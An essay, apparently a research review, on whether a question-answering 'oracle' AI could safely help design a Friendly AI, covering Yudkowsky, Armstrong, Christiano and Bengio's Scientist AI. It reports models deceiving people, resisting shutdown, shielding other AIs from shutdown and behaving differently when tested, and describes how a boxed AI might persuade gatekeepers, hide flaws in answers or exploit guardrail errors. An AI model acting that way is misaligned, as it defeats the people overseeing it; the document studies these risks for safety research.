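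Yudkowsky admitted that he had picked a silly version of the proposal, though one he had heard people make. A finite penalty would fix the arithmetic, but the designers would still have to specify which effects count. People use human concepts and values to decide which effects are important. "Programmers", "questions" and "the way the programmers meant them" are also human concepts, and Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to divide up the world differently. He called it "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem" to make an oracle that works as people imagine, though he did not call an oracle impossible.

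Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes the same difficulty in confining an oracle. A rule that keeps the oracle in its box needs a definition of the oracle, presumably covering every exact or slightly modified copy of its code. It also needs a definition of staying in the box that allows waste heat to leave. Both definitions have to keep their meaning if the oracle discovers that electrons do not exist in the way its programmers believed.

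The last proposal is to ask the oracle for the solution. Yudkowsky's test question was "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" An oracle that can answer this in plain English must already understand what "the right thing" means. He called such an oracle "FAI-complete", by analogy with "AI-complete" problems, which are as hard as building a full general intelligence. A Friendly AI could serve as an oracle, and an oracle of this kind already contains what a Friendly AI needs. If so, neither is easier to build. The oracle would also have to keep to answering questions through a billion changes to its own code, so the problem of keeping goals stable remains.

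Even an oracle that worked would leave people to manage the consequences. Yudkowsky was uneasy about human minds wielding powers that no human could have invented, whereas a Friendly AI would foresee the results of its actions and care about them. In response, a commenter compared two rooms, one where an oracle answers scientific problems on slips of paper and one where a team of scientists answers them by doing experiments, and asked why the first should be more dangerous if the answers are the same. Somebody replied that a scientist who notices a danger might decide not to develop the idea and would mention the implications, while an oracle might do neither. The rooms are equally safe only if the oracle's answers include the same warnings, which requires it to know what people care about.

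### The "Friendly Oracle AI"

A reader of *Dreams of Friendliness* asked whether it would be worth making the first Friendly AI an oracle anyway, as a precaution, and suggested that this might add only two bits of safety to the fifty the theory already supplied. Each bit presumably halves the chance of disaster, so fifty bits reduce it to about one in a quadrillion and two more reduce it to about one in 4.5 quadrillion, a difference that hardly matters. The precaution is worth most to a team that distrusts its theory. If the theory leaves a one-in-two chance of disaster, two more bits reduce it to one in eight.

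Yudkowsky answered that he re-examined the oracle idea every year or so, because Bostrom thought it might be important and he did not disagree with Bostrom lightly. He wanted to call it a "Friendly Oracle AI", since its builders would not skip any of the theory, the proofs or the AI's understanding of "should". It would check the distant effects of its answers and could refuse to give them. Each year he asked himself whether restricting such a machine to answers would still add much safety.

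One commenter thought an oracle would be useful only for reviewing the plans for an unrestricted Friendly AI. A bug that would be catastrophic in the unrestricted version might do no great harm in the oracle, which could then report it. This would catch mistakes that leave the oracle's judgement intact, but an oracle that misunderstood "should" would probably approve the same mistake in the plans.

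If Yudkowsky was right that a useful oracle needs the complete theory, a team that had the theory could build an oracle with little risk but would have little need for one. The high value of o would apply to a team that built an oracle because it hoped to do without the theory. Yudkowsky was arguing against that kind of team, which is also the kind that would gain most from a safe oracle.

Armstrong conceded much of this. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, he calls his review of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise", and he, Sandberg and Bostrom reach the same verdict in *Thinking inside the box*. He found that physical methods were not enough to make an oracle safe and that the others were insufficient, problematic or even dangerous. He also wrote that designing a provably safe goal is not much simpler for an oracle than for any other AI. Anyone who managed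 it could most likely build a Friendly AI too, and would not need to restrict the machine to answering questions.

The oracle problem can probably be both "strictly simpler" and "not much simpler" only if the two phrases refer to different standards. The two sides roughly agree that proving an oracle safe would not be much easier than proving a Friendly AI safe. Armstrong's case is for an oracle without such a proof, protected by several imperfect methods at once, some of which work only on a machine that stays in a box. He thought these methods were weak because hardly anyone had studied them, and he expected a lot of progress from relatively little effort. Yudkowsky did not think such unproven safeguards would hold against a superintelligence.

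### Questions that avoid the problem

Much of Yudkowsky's argument does not apply to questions that are narrow, formal and easy to check, such as Slepnev's request for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematical notation fixes what counts as a proof, so the AI does not have to work out what the person asking meant. A simple program can check every step of the proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. This is why Yudkowsky could allow a component that only produces proofs.

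The search for a proof may still be dangerous. More computing power could help a powerful AI find one, as it could with almost any goal, so the AI has to stay confined while it searches. Limiting the system's knowledge to mathematics helps, because it then knows nothing about its builders or the building it runs in and has little information to plan with.

Other questions depend more on human values and are harder to check.

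| Question | Does a good answer depend on what people value? | How could people check it? |
|---|---|---|
| What is a proof of this theorem? | No | A simple program checks each step |
| What shape does this protein fold into? | No | By experiment |
| What protein would treat this disease? | Partly, because side effects matter | By experiment, though some harms may appear late |
| What would happen if we adopted this plan? | Yes, because the answer has to pick out the consequences that matter | Mostly by waiting |
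| What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing? | Entirely | Nobody has a reliable test |

An oracle could fail on the lower rows without saying anything false. A plan has countless consequences, and an accurate answer can leave out the one people would have cared about most. Follow-up questions help if somebody already suspects where the danger lies. One of Armstrong's critics imagined a paperclip manufacturer who asks how to make paperclips and receives the design for an AI that would turn everything into paperclips. The manufacturer then asks for a method he would be willing to use, and receives an innocuous-looking design for the same kind of machine.

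A safe oracle for the upper rows is therefore probably much easier to build than a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's argument that the two are equally hard seems right for the bottom row, at least if the oracle has to supply the whole answer at once. The oracle risk, o, is low or high depending on which oracle a team means to build. Whether the easier oracle could help specify values is a separate question.

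### Can answers alone steer people?

A confined oracle can still influence whoever reads its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded three of five human gatekeepers to let him out. Five games are a small sample, and a player who would lose only ten dollars by letting the AI out may not behave like a guard who believes the world is at risk. Researchers have since studied persuasion by real AI systems on a much larger scale.

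*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In most of them, British participants rated a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner, and rated it again. They did not know whether the partner was human or an AI. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and were paid to research topics they had chosen. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

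After two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, the debaters were still about four points behind. But when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies before coaching averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how many factual claims it can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

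This weakens the idea that readers will notice when an oracle misleads them. It supports limiting how much an oracle can write, although a far stronger system might need fewer words. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A team might therefore be less swayed by an oracle's advice if it waits before acting and doesn't reread the advice. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger, so the experiments provide little evidence about trained staff who know that they are dealing with a potentially hostile machine.

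Covert persuasion had much less effect in a longer experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. The researchers concluded that earlier studies probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reaches a similar view on wider grounds, accepting that AI beats the best human persuaders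 in studies but finding no evidence of comparable effects outside them.

That reassurance applies less well to an oracle. Ordinary users may seldom bring up the policy a chatbot is trying to influence them on, but a team using an oracle to design a Friendly AI would raise the relevant subject all day and would be looking for reasons to change its mind. The team's situation would combine the hidden motive of the eight-week condition with the close attention of the open conversation, a combination Velez and colleagues did not test.

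An experiment by Anthropic comes closer. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report in Russian, 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advice programme for farmers. They made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. The researchers had secretly set each agent to favour one option, chosen by coin toss, and to argue for it without distorting the data. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. Those who first preferred the other option switched in 60 percent of cases. Afterwards, about half regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's.

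The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, and neither option was plainly wrong, so the result does not show that an AI can talk experts into an obvious mistake. But designing a Friendly AI would involve many choices between defensible options, and an oracle might influence all of them without lying.

Accuracy still helps. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had almost 4,000 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, but it raised belief much less when the researchers told it to give only accurate information. This supports Armstrong's emphasis on accuracy, but these models followed the instruction, and a superintelligence with bad goals might not.

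In all these experiments, people told the AI what to argue for. The results therefore indicate how much harm an oracle with bad goals might do through its answers, but not how likely it is to have such goals. Armstrong saw reason for concern about that likelihood because an oracle trained on human approval also learns which responses win people over. The risk is smallest for questions like the first one in the table, because a program that checks each step of a proof will reject an invalid one however persuasive it sounds.

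## Can an AI be built that only predicts and wants nothing?

In the persuasion experiments, people gave the AI a position to argue for. Several researchers have tried to design an oracle that would have nothing to argue for because it has no stake in what its readers do. They usually start with a predictor, which answers questions about the world with a forecast or a probability. The obvious way to train a predictor is to reward it for being right, but this causes problems.

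### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a bank's depositors believe an oracle's forecasts. If the oracle announces a 10 percent chance that the bank will fail this month, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance really is 10 percent. If it announces 99 percent, they rush to withdraw, and the chance really is 99 percent.

The two forecasts don't score equally well, though. A common rule counts failure as 1 and survival as 0, and penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. When the forecast and the true chance are both p, the average penalty is p(1 − p). That is 0.09 for the 10 percent forecast and 0.0099 for the 99 percent forecast, so the penalty for the announcement that ruins the bank is about one-ninth as large. This difference arises even though nobody gave the oracle a goal of harming banks, because a bank in the middle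 of a run is easier to predict than a healthy one.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who leads research at the nonprofit LawZero, described a more extreme case in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A system that maximises its accuracy over the whole future might lie today to get more computing power, or to make the world simpler, since a world without people would be much easier to predict.

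When each of several forecasts would come true if the oracle made it, the oracle needs some way to choose among them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that we would like it to choose the one that is best for humanity. But then it has to know what is best for humanity, which is the problem people hoped to avoid by building an oracle. The post recommends a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores the effects of its prediction when it chooses what to predict.

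### Armstrong's two designs

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that maximises its reward. They also assume that at least one message it could send would lead its readers to release it, and that escape brings the highest reward available. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle always sends such a message.

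Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the machine shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally the draw causes an "erasure": nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the oracle against it. The reward is

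R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The rule has to be "proper", meaning that the best average score goes to an honest estimate of the expected value. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is an example.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so manipulating readers earns it nothing. The best-scoring answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. For the bank, that is the chance of failure if no forecast appears. The panic that a 99 percent forecast would cause does not raise the oracle's score.

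A small simulation shows how this reduces accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to published forecasts. Publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle forecasts 6, it earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in the erased cases but not for the published forecasts, because profits came out 30 percent higher than forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would have been exactly right (4.2 + 6.3), but training does not reward this oracle for finding it.

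The design assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scorer and that erased answers stay hidden. It also assumes that people don't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might foresee this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. The scorer also has to be able to measure the outcome. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work produces a useful answer only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs.

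The low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a short list of answers that its builders consider safe. If the question is which company's shares will do best this week, the reward can be

R = (n − k) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of companies on the list and k is the rank that the chosen company achieves. With five companies, picking the best earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0.

People read this oracle's answer and act on it before it receives its reward, so it can still gain from a forecast that makes itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend it for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. These include some questions of judgement, such as which research project on a list is most promising. A funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice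 turns out.

This design's safety depends on the list and on the oracle caring only about the reward for its next answer. An oracle that cared about more than that could split a dangerous message across many answers that each look harmless. Several oracles could do the same together. If builders trust messages of up to five bits, one oracle can choose among 32 answers and two can jointly choose among 1,024, but two messages that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow combining them only if people can check and reward the first message before they ask for the second.

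Neither oracle could provide a complete design for a Friendly AI. No automatic system could score the design after an erasure, and nobody could put it on a list of safe answers without already having it.

### Scientist AI

Armstrong's designs leave a dangerous motive in place but make acting on it useless or impossible. Bengio and his colleagues want to train a system in which the motive never forms. Their paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) asked whether AI based on machine learning could come with a probabilistic guarantee of safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) made the fuller proposal, called Scientist AI.

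Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference system uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Ideally, those probabilities would be Bayesian: the system would start with a weight for every theory it can express, favouring simple ones, then shift weight towards theories that explain the data well, and answer by averaging their predictions by weight. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the evidence equally well, but one gives a proposed action a 2 percent chance of causing harm and the other gives it 60 percent. The system should answer 31 percent, whereas an AI that settled on the more convenient theory would answer 2 percent.

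The training objective doesn't depend on anything the system does to the world. It has a single best solution, and Bengio and his co-authors expect more computing power to bring the system closer to it. As a further precaution, people can ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence, as with the counterfactual oracle.

The 2025 paper proposes using Scientist AI to speed up scientific research, to check AI agents' actions and block harmful ones, and to help build more intelligent AI safely. The last use is effectively the oracle-first path.

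Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, explain the underlying idea without mathematics. They treat agency as combining intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. A system needs all three to be a serious danger, so they propose to limit its goals and affordances while leaving its understanding unlimited.

Ordinary language models learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and some of that text is false. LawZero proposes labelling such text with its source, so the training data would record that a particular person said "the Earth is flat" in a particular place and year. That record is true even though the claim is false, and the system has to explain it. Many flat-Earth posts would then teach the system about the people who write them, without making it any more likely to agree. Only things like proofs, measurements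 and the output of computer programs would appear as unlabelled factual statements. People can later use the same unlabelled form to ask what the system considers true, rather than what somebody would say.

Scientist AI also uses a generator to propose hypotheses and arguments and a separate estimator to assign them probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's older argument that answering well requires a search and therefore goals, because most of the searching happens in the generator, whose ideas are not relied on until the estimator has judged them.

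To keep the estimator neutral, its developers must never train it on the consequences of its own answers. LawZero calls this property consequence invariance. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why it matters with a point that moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor that had acquired the goal of moving the point to position 10 could forecast 3/4 whenever the point was to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right. Because its forecasts would all be accurate, no test of accuracy would reveal that it was steering the point.

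A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat left and right symmetrically, so it can't pull the point towards 10 from both sides. It could still pull the point towards zero, because that behaviour stays the same when left and right are swapped. The paper acknowledges this gap. The protection covers only outcomes with an equally likely counterpart, and the paper doesn't analyse how many real harms have one.

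Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this predictor is supposed to take its own influence into account. Its developers ask what would happen if it gave a particular answer, and repeat the question for different answers. A surrounding program then looks for a forecast that remains correct after its release. In the company example it would find 10.5, so the method could in principle recover the accuracy that Armstrong's design gives up. For the bank it would find both 10 and 99 percent, and would choose between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful forecast. The choice that *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns about still has to be made, but this rule makes it instead of the trained network. The method also depends on accurate answers to all those what-if questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem.

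### The safety case of July 2026

A predictor might become dangerous before training reaches its target, even if that target is harmless. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* contains a theorem about that risk.

Designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before every answer is released, a guardrail uses the predictor itself to estimate how much releasing it would raise the odds of that event, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the guardrail withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers taken together would raise the odds beyond a set limit.

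Training involves chance, so the same procedure could produce many different predictors. Bengio and his co-authors group them by loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when the networks are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a group. The theorem is:

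Chance of producing a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The bound holds because, in every group, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C times what it was before, and so at most C × R. The overall chance is an average over the groups, so it can't exceed C × R either. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a billion. If C is also a trillion, the bound is 1, so it doesn't limit the chance.

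The safety case therefore depends on the arguments that R is tiny and C is modest. The argument for a tiny R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. The paper gives the example of a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, with the guardrail wrongly approving 100 messages to each. If 1 percent of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000. The argument for a modest C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours harmful predictors, so it could favour them only by accident.

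The figure of 1 in 10^20,000 is an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the argument for a tiny R needs something close to independence. The 10,000 messages are similar, and one network judges them all. If 1 percent of predictors have a blind spot for gradual manipulation, then about 1 percent approve every message, and R is at least 1 in 100. The paper concedes that its estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along directions that the loss hardly penalises, and a blind spot of that kind can arise without a hidden goal or coordination.

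Nobody can yet calculate C or R for a real system. The paper, which contains no experiments, proposes that testers search for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove that claim.

The theorem's other assumptions are also substantial. Developers have to train on labelled data from the beginning, and nobody can have rigged the initial weights or the choice of data. The ideal Bayesian predictor must be safe behind the guardrail, although many individually acceptable answers might add up to a harmful whole. Safety is defined relative to what that predictor could know, so the guarantee doesn't cover dangers that the data don't reveal. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, or agents built from the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but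 has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is a fair description of what the theorem would mean if its assumptions held.

### Could the predictor hide something?

A predictor that accounts for its own influence needs some model of itself. A sceptic may worry that a system able to represent itself, its users and the effects of its answers has most of what it needs to scheme. Bengio and his co-authors reply that predicting an agent is different from being one, just as a historian can explain a war without wanting to win it. Their predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

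A more difficult worry is that the network might have learned things that its answers don't reflect. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) claims a limited solution, in which the predictor's answers may leave out things it has learned but won't contain lies. The system has to state its reasons in ordinary language and give each one a probability, and training penalises probabilities that contradict one another.

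The July 2026 paper acknowledges that the network might never express some beliefs because it has no words for them. It also considers a hidden process in the network that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. It argues that such a process would have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, and that the theorem makes those patterns improbable. This defence is therefore no stronger than the arguments about C and R.

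### From predictor to agent

A good predictor is easy to turn into something that acts. A program can list possible actions, use the predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, and then carry it out. People used to raise this as an objection to Scientist AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio presents it as the next stage of the plan.

LawZero wants to use the predictor first as a guardrail for other companies' agents, and later to build agents from it. In those agents, a surrounding program would use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and, separately, how likely it is to cause harm. Society would decide how much risk of harm is acceptable. The agents' goals would be written where people could read them, instead of emerging unseen during training.

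Bengio sees a danger in pairing a guardrail with a separately trained agent, because the agent may search for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000 and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 10,000 harmful plans has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Bengio proposes training one network to do both jobs together, so that the part choosing actions never learns to exploit cases where the part judging harm is unreliable. The network would also estimate how reliable each of its probabilities is, and the program would reject actions for which that reliability was low.

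He told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics behind the predictor's guarantee extends to agents of this kind. The paper published two months later does not cover agents, and LawZero describes them as current research.

The extension also makes the definition of harm matter more. The July 2026 paper says that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that a predictor can manage with an imperfect one because the definition affects only what the guardrail withholds. When an agent searches for effective plans, however, the most effective plan may be one that the definition fails to cover. Bengio replies, in part, that people can describe harm in ordinary language. If a description has several plausible readings, the predictor should spread its probability over them, and the guardrail will probably refuse. This helps with ambiguous descriptions,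 but not with harms that nobody thought to describe.

This plan is the main current version of the oracle-first path, but it differs from the one people debated in 2011. They imagined researchers using an oracle's advice to write a Friendly AI themselves, and other current plans would still use a predictor for alignment research. Bengio wants the oracle to become the core of the later machine. Nobody would have to translate its advice into a new design, and whatever made the predictor honest might carry over, but so would any blind spot. The result would also fall short of a Friendly AI as most people in the early dispute used the term. It would be a genie that pursues its users' goals within fixed limits on harm, and it would still need people to give it good goals.

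### What it would cost

Bengio expects training to cost about as much as for an ordinary model of the same size. Developers could keep their existing networks, methods and raw text, and would change only the labelling and the training objective. He also expects better performance, because the system has to reason in explicit steps and look for causes. If that were clearly true, companies would have a strong commercial reason to switch. He thinks they haven't switched because competition keeps them focused on small improvements to the current approach, and because he had not yet published the mathematics when he gave the interview.

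A company that used Scientist AI only as a guardrail would have to pay for a second model. The interviewer suggested that this would roughly double the computing cost, and Bengio agreed, though he thought a specialised guardrail might need less computing. A cheaper option is to take an existing model and continue training it with the new objective. Bengio thinks the result would "probably" be fine, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to systems trained this way from the start.

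LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy by the time of the interview and expected hundreds of millions from governments. Bengio estimated that a full-scale model would cost billions. He planned to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion adjustable weights, and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size. He also planned to retrain larger existing models and see whether they became less deceptive as training went on. Comparing ability has already proved difficult, since LawZero found that most openly available models lose points on standard tests after a little retraining on any data. Their developers had probably fitted them too closely to those tests.

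The interview's host, Rob Wiblin, notes that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. He also raises with Bengio the argument that reducing the risk of disaster from 50 to 10 percent by patching today's systems would be worth four times as much as a perfect method that removed the last 10 points. This assumes that the patches work. Bengio doubts that they will against a system clever enough to evade them, but he wants people to pursue both approaches.

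### Honesty in ordinary models

Recent results from ordinary models support part of Bengio's case. Developers usually reward a model for answers that people approve of, and people can approve of an answer that isn't true. Bengio and colleagues cite research on models that flatter their users, sometimes endorsing a vulnerable person's dangerous beliefs or plans, and experiments in which models deceived people or resisted being shut down. Rewarding approval may not be the only cause. Bengio thinks models also pick up human drives from the text they imitate. He told 80,000 Hours that some models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown, which he finds hard to explain as a way of earning reward.

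Bengio said in the same interview that the most advanced models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. If so, a finished model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Developers rely heavily on such tests, and UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on how well people can audit and monitor it.

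Models may be able to detect training as well as tests. Researchers at LawZero disturbed the internal activity of several open models while the models read a particular sentence, either by switching off part of that activity or by adding random noise to it. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from a few examples to tell the two disturbances apart. Developers have switched off part of a model's activity in this way during training, so a model might in principle detect the disturbance and recognise that it is being trained.

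These findings are a good reason to look for a training method that doesn't reward the appearance of honesty, but they don't show that Scientist AI is one. Its training also penalises written reasons that don't fit together, so a system might learn to give reasons that do fit together but are not the ones it relies on. Bengio and his co-authors reply that the stated reasons feed directly into the final probability, so false ones should make the predictions worse. Developers could test this by altering the stated reasons and checking whether the probabilities change as they should. They could also check whether the reasons that improve the predictions are true, but only for questions with known answers, which don't include the ones that matter most for building a Friendly AI.

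## What could an oracle contribute to the design of a Friendly AI?

Even if a team builds an oracle without mishap, the oracle-first path is worthwhile only if the oracle's answers bring the remaining risk, r, well below the direct risk, f. The sceptics of 2011 doubted that they would. Supporters rarely said exactly what they would ask the oracle, though how much its answers could reduce the risk depends heavily on the questions.

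### Asking for the whole design

The simplest request is "How do we build a Friendly AI?" The objection in 2011 was that the oracle would not know what the people asking meant by this, and that they would not know either. The first part of the objection is now weak, because an AI that has learned from enough human writing can usually work out what a vague request means. The second part still holds, because if people have not decided how much a Friendly AI should care about animals, or about people who do not exist yet, they have no intention for the oracle to uncover. A careful oracle could list the open choices and ask for decisions, but the design would still depend on how good those decisions were.

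A request this open also gives the oracle a lot of influence. In the LessWrong post *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano (2010) argues that when a problem has several correct answers, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to give. An AI design might run to millions of lines and have countless acceptable variants, which gives a hostile oracle plenty of room to hide a flaw.

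One commenter under the post suggested asking instead for a textbook on the theory of Friendliness, with exercises, so that the team could build the AI themselves and understand why it worked. The commenter then mocked the idea that readers would be safe from a superintelligence with a motive to deceive them, and proposed that several generations of researchers each learn from a textbook and write a new one for the next, in the hope that any delicate manipulation would be lost along the way. Christiano was not reassured, because a book that could take over its readers' minds could also make them write another such book.

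Someone else doubted that words and diagrams, read slowly on paper, could take over anyone's mind. I find a more mundane worry from the same discussion more convincing, that the textbook's argument might have a real gap hidden by very persuasive hand-waving.

 Rewriting the book would expose the hole only if somebody noticed the missing step while trying to teach it.

### A design that comes with a proof

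Christiano proposed isolating a superintelligence that might be unfriendly and accepting from it only an AI that passes an automatic test of friendliness. For example, the superintelligence could write a proof that the AI is friendly, and a simple program could check the proof.

Yudkowsky replied that the plan needs three things to be true at once, and that he thought the combination very unlikely:

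- People can prove that a mind is Friendly even if a hostile superintelligence built it.
- People can build a hostile superintelligence.
- People cannot build a Friendly AI directly.

Using a superintelligence to help build a Friendly AI makes sense only if people can build the superintelligence, can verify its work even if it is hostile, and cannot build a Friendly AI themselves.

Meeting one of the conditions also makes another less likely. If the three were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, all three would hold 12.5 percent of the time. But if people who can verify a hostile builder's work could build their own Friendly AI 90 percent of the time, the chance would drop to 2.5 percent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1).

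Yudkowsky expected this conflict because of the kind of proof he had in mind. It would start from a fairly simple program, written by people with good intentions, and show that those intentions survive a billion rewrites. Such a proof could only preserve existing Friendliness. A finished AI from a hostile builder has no such starting point, so a proof that its goals are good would have to rely on the code alone. He expected this to require considerably stronger techniques, and a team that had them would presumably have the weaker ones too.

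Christiano disagreed. He thought it very unlikely that people would be able to build a Friendly AI before they could build a hostile one, so he expected the second and third conditions to both hold at the same time for at least a while. He also thought Yudkowsky underestimated what it means to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would need only a formal language in which they could state what Friendliness is and a far greater intelligence could find a proof, even if they didn't know how to prove an AI Friendly themselves.

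Mathematics has many examples of that gap. Fermat's last theorem fits on one line, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. With Friendliness, however, the hard part may be stating the problem. Christiano conceded that stating it formally might be as hard as the original problem.

He proposed a partial solution. Any theory of Friendliness, he argued, would let people verify at least some restricted class of programs. On Yudkowsky's theory, for example, the superintelligence could show that it derived its AI from a program already known to be Friendly, and that each step preserved Friendliness. This would help, because the superintelligence would supply the improvements and the checker would confirm each step. But the team would still have to write the initial Friendly program, so the oracle would contribute intelligence but not good goals.

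Even a flawless proof shows only that a design meets the formal definition. People still have to judge whether the definition matches what they want. A hostile designer would search for a gap between the two that a well-meaning designer would hit only by accident. One commenter on a related post compared the problem to cryptography, where people still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of work on how to state and prove security claims, and expected proofs of Friendliness to be far more error-prone.

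### Formal problems only

Under a more modest plan, humans design the AI and give the oracle only those problems whose answers a program can check. The oracle might prove that a method of self-modification leaves an AI's goals unchanged, or find an input on which a piece of code violates its specification. If a question has a single correct answer, the oracle cannot influence anyone by choosing among answers.

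In the 2011 discussion, a sceptic used a thought experiment to try to show the limits of what an oracle could contribute: "Assume you have a working halting oracle. Now what?" A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can always tell correctly whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this in every case.

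Such a device would transform mathematics. Somebody could write a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stops only if it finds one. If the device reports that the program never stops, the hypothesis is true. The device can also deliver proofs, although it only answers yes or no. To get the first bit of a proof, somebody could write a program that tries every possible proof beginning with 1 and stops if one is valid. The same method gives each later bit, so a proof a million bits long takes about a million questions.

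The same method can find any object that somebody can write a test for, including an AI design. But nobody can write a test for whether an AI is good. Suppose the team uses 1,000 moral dilemmas with approved answers as the test. The device might produce a program that stores the answers and does something terrible when given a new dilemma. Unlimited mathematical power does little to solve the problem of specifying values.

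The sceptic was wrong to call this an upper bound on the usefulness of oracles. A halting oracle has more computing power than any real one, but it contains no information about the world. A real oracle might explain how people use the word "fair", point out that a question rests on a confusion, or suggest a definition that nobody had thought of. With enough recorded data, a halting oracle could partly make up for this, because it would let people weigh every program that might have produced the data and predict from the best ones, but somebody would still have to state each question exactly.

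The thought experiment also included an aside that you could "get inside" and have infinite time to think, which weakens its sceptical conclusion. For example, you could write a program that emulates thoughtful people debating an ethical question for a million years and halts only if they end by answering yes. The halting oracle would immediately tell you whether the program halts, and therefore whether they answered yes. This would help with values, provided that people trusted the emulated debaters.

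### Help in specifying values

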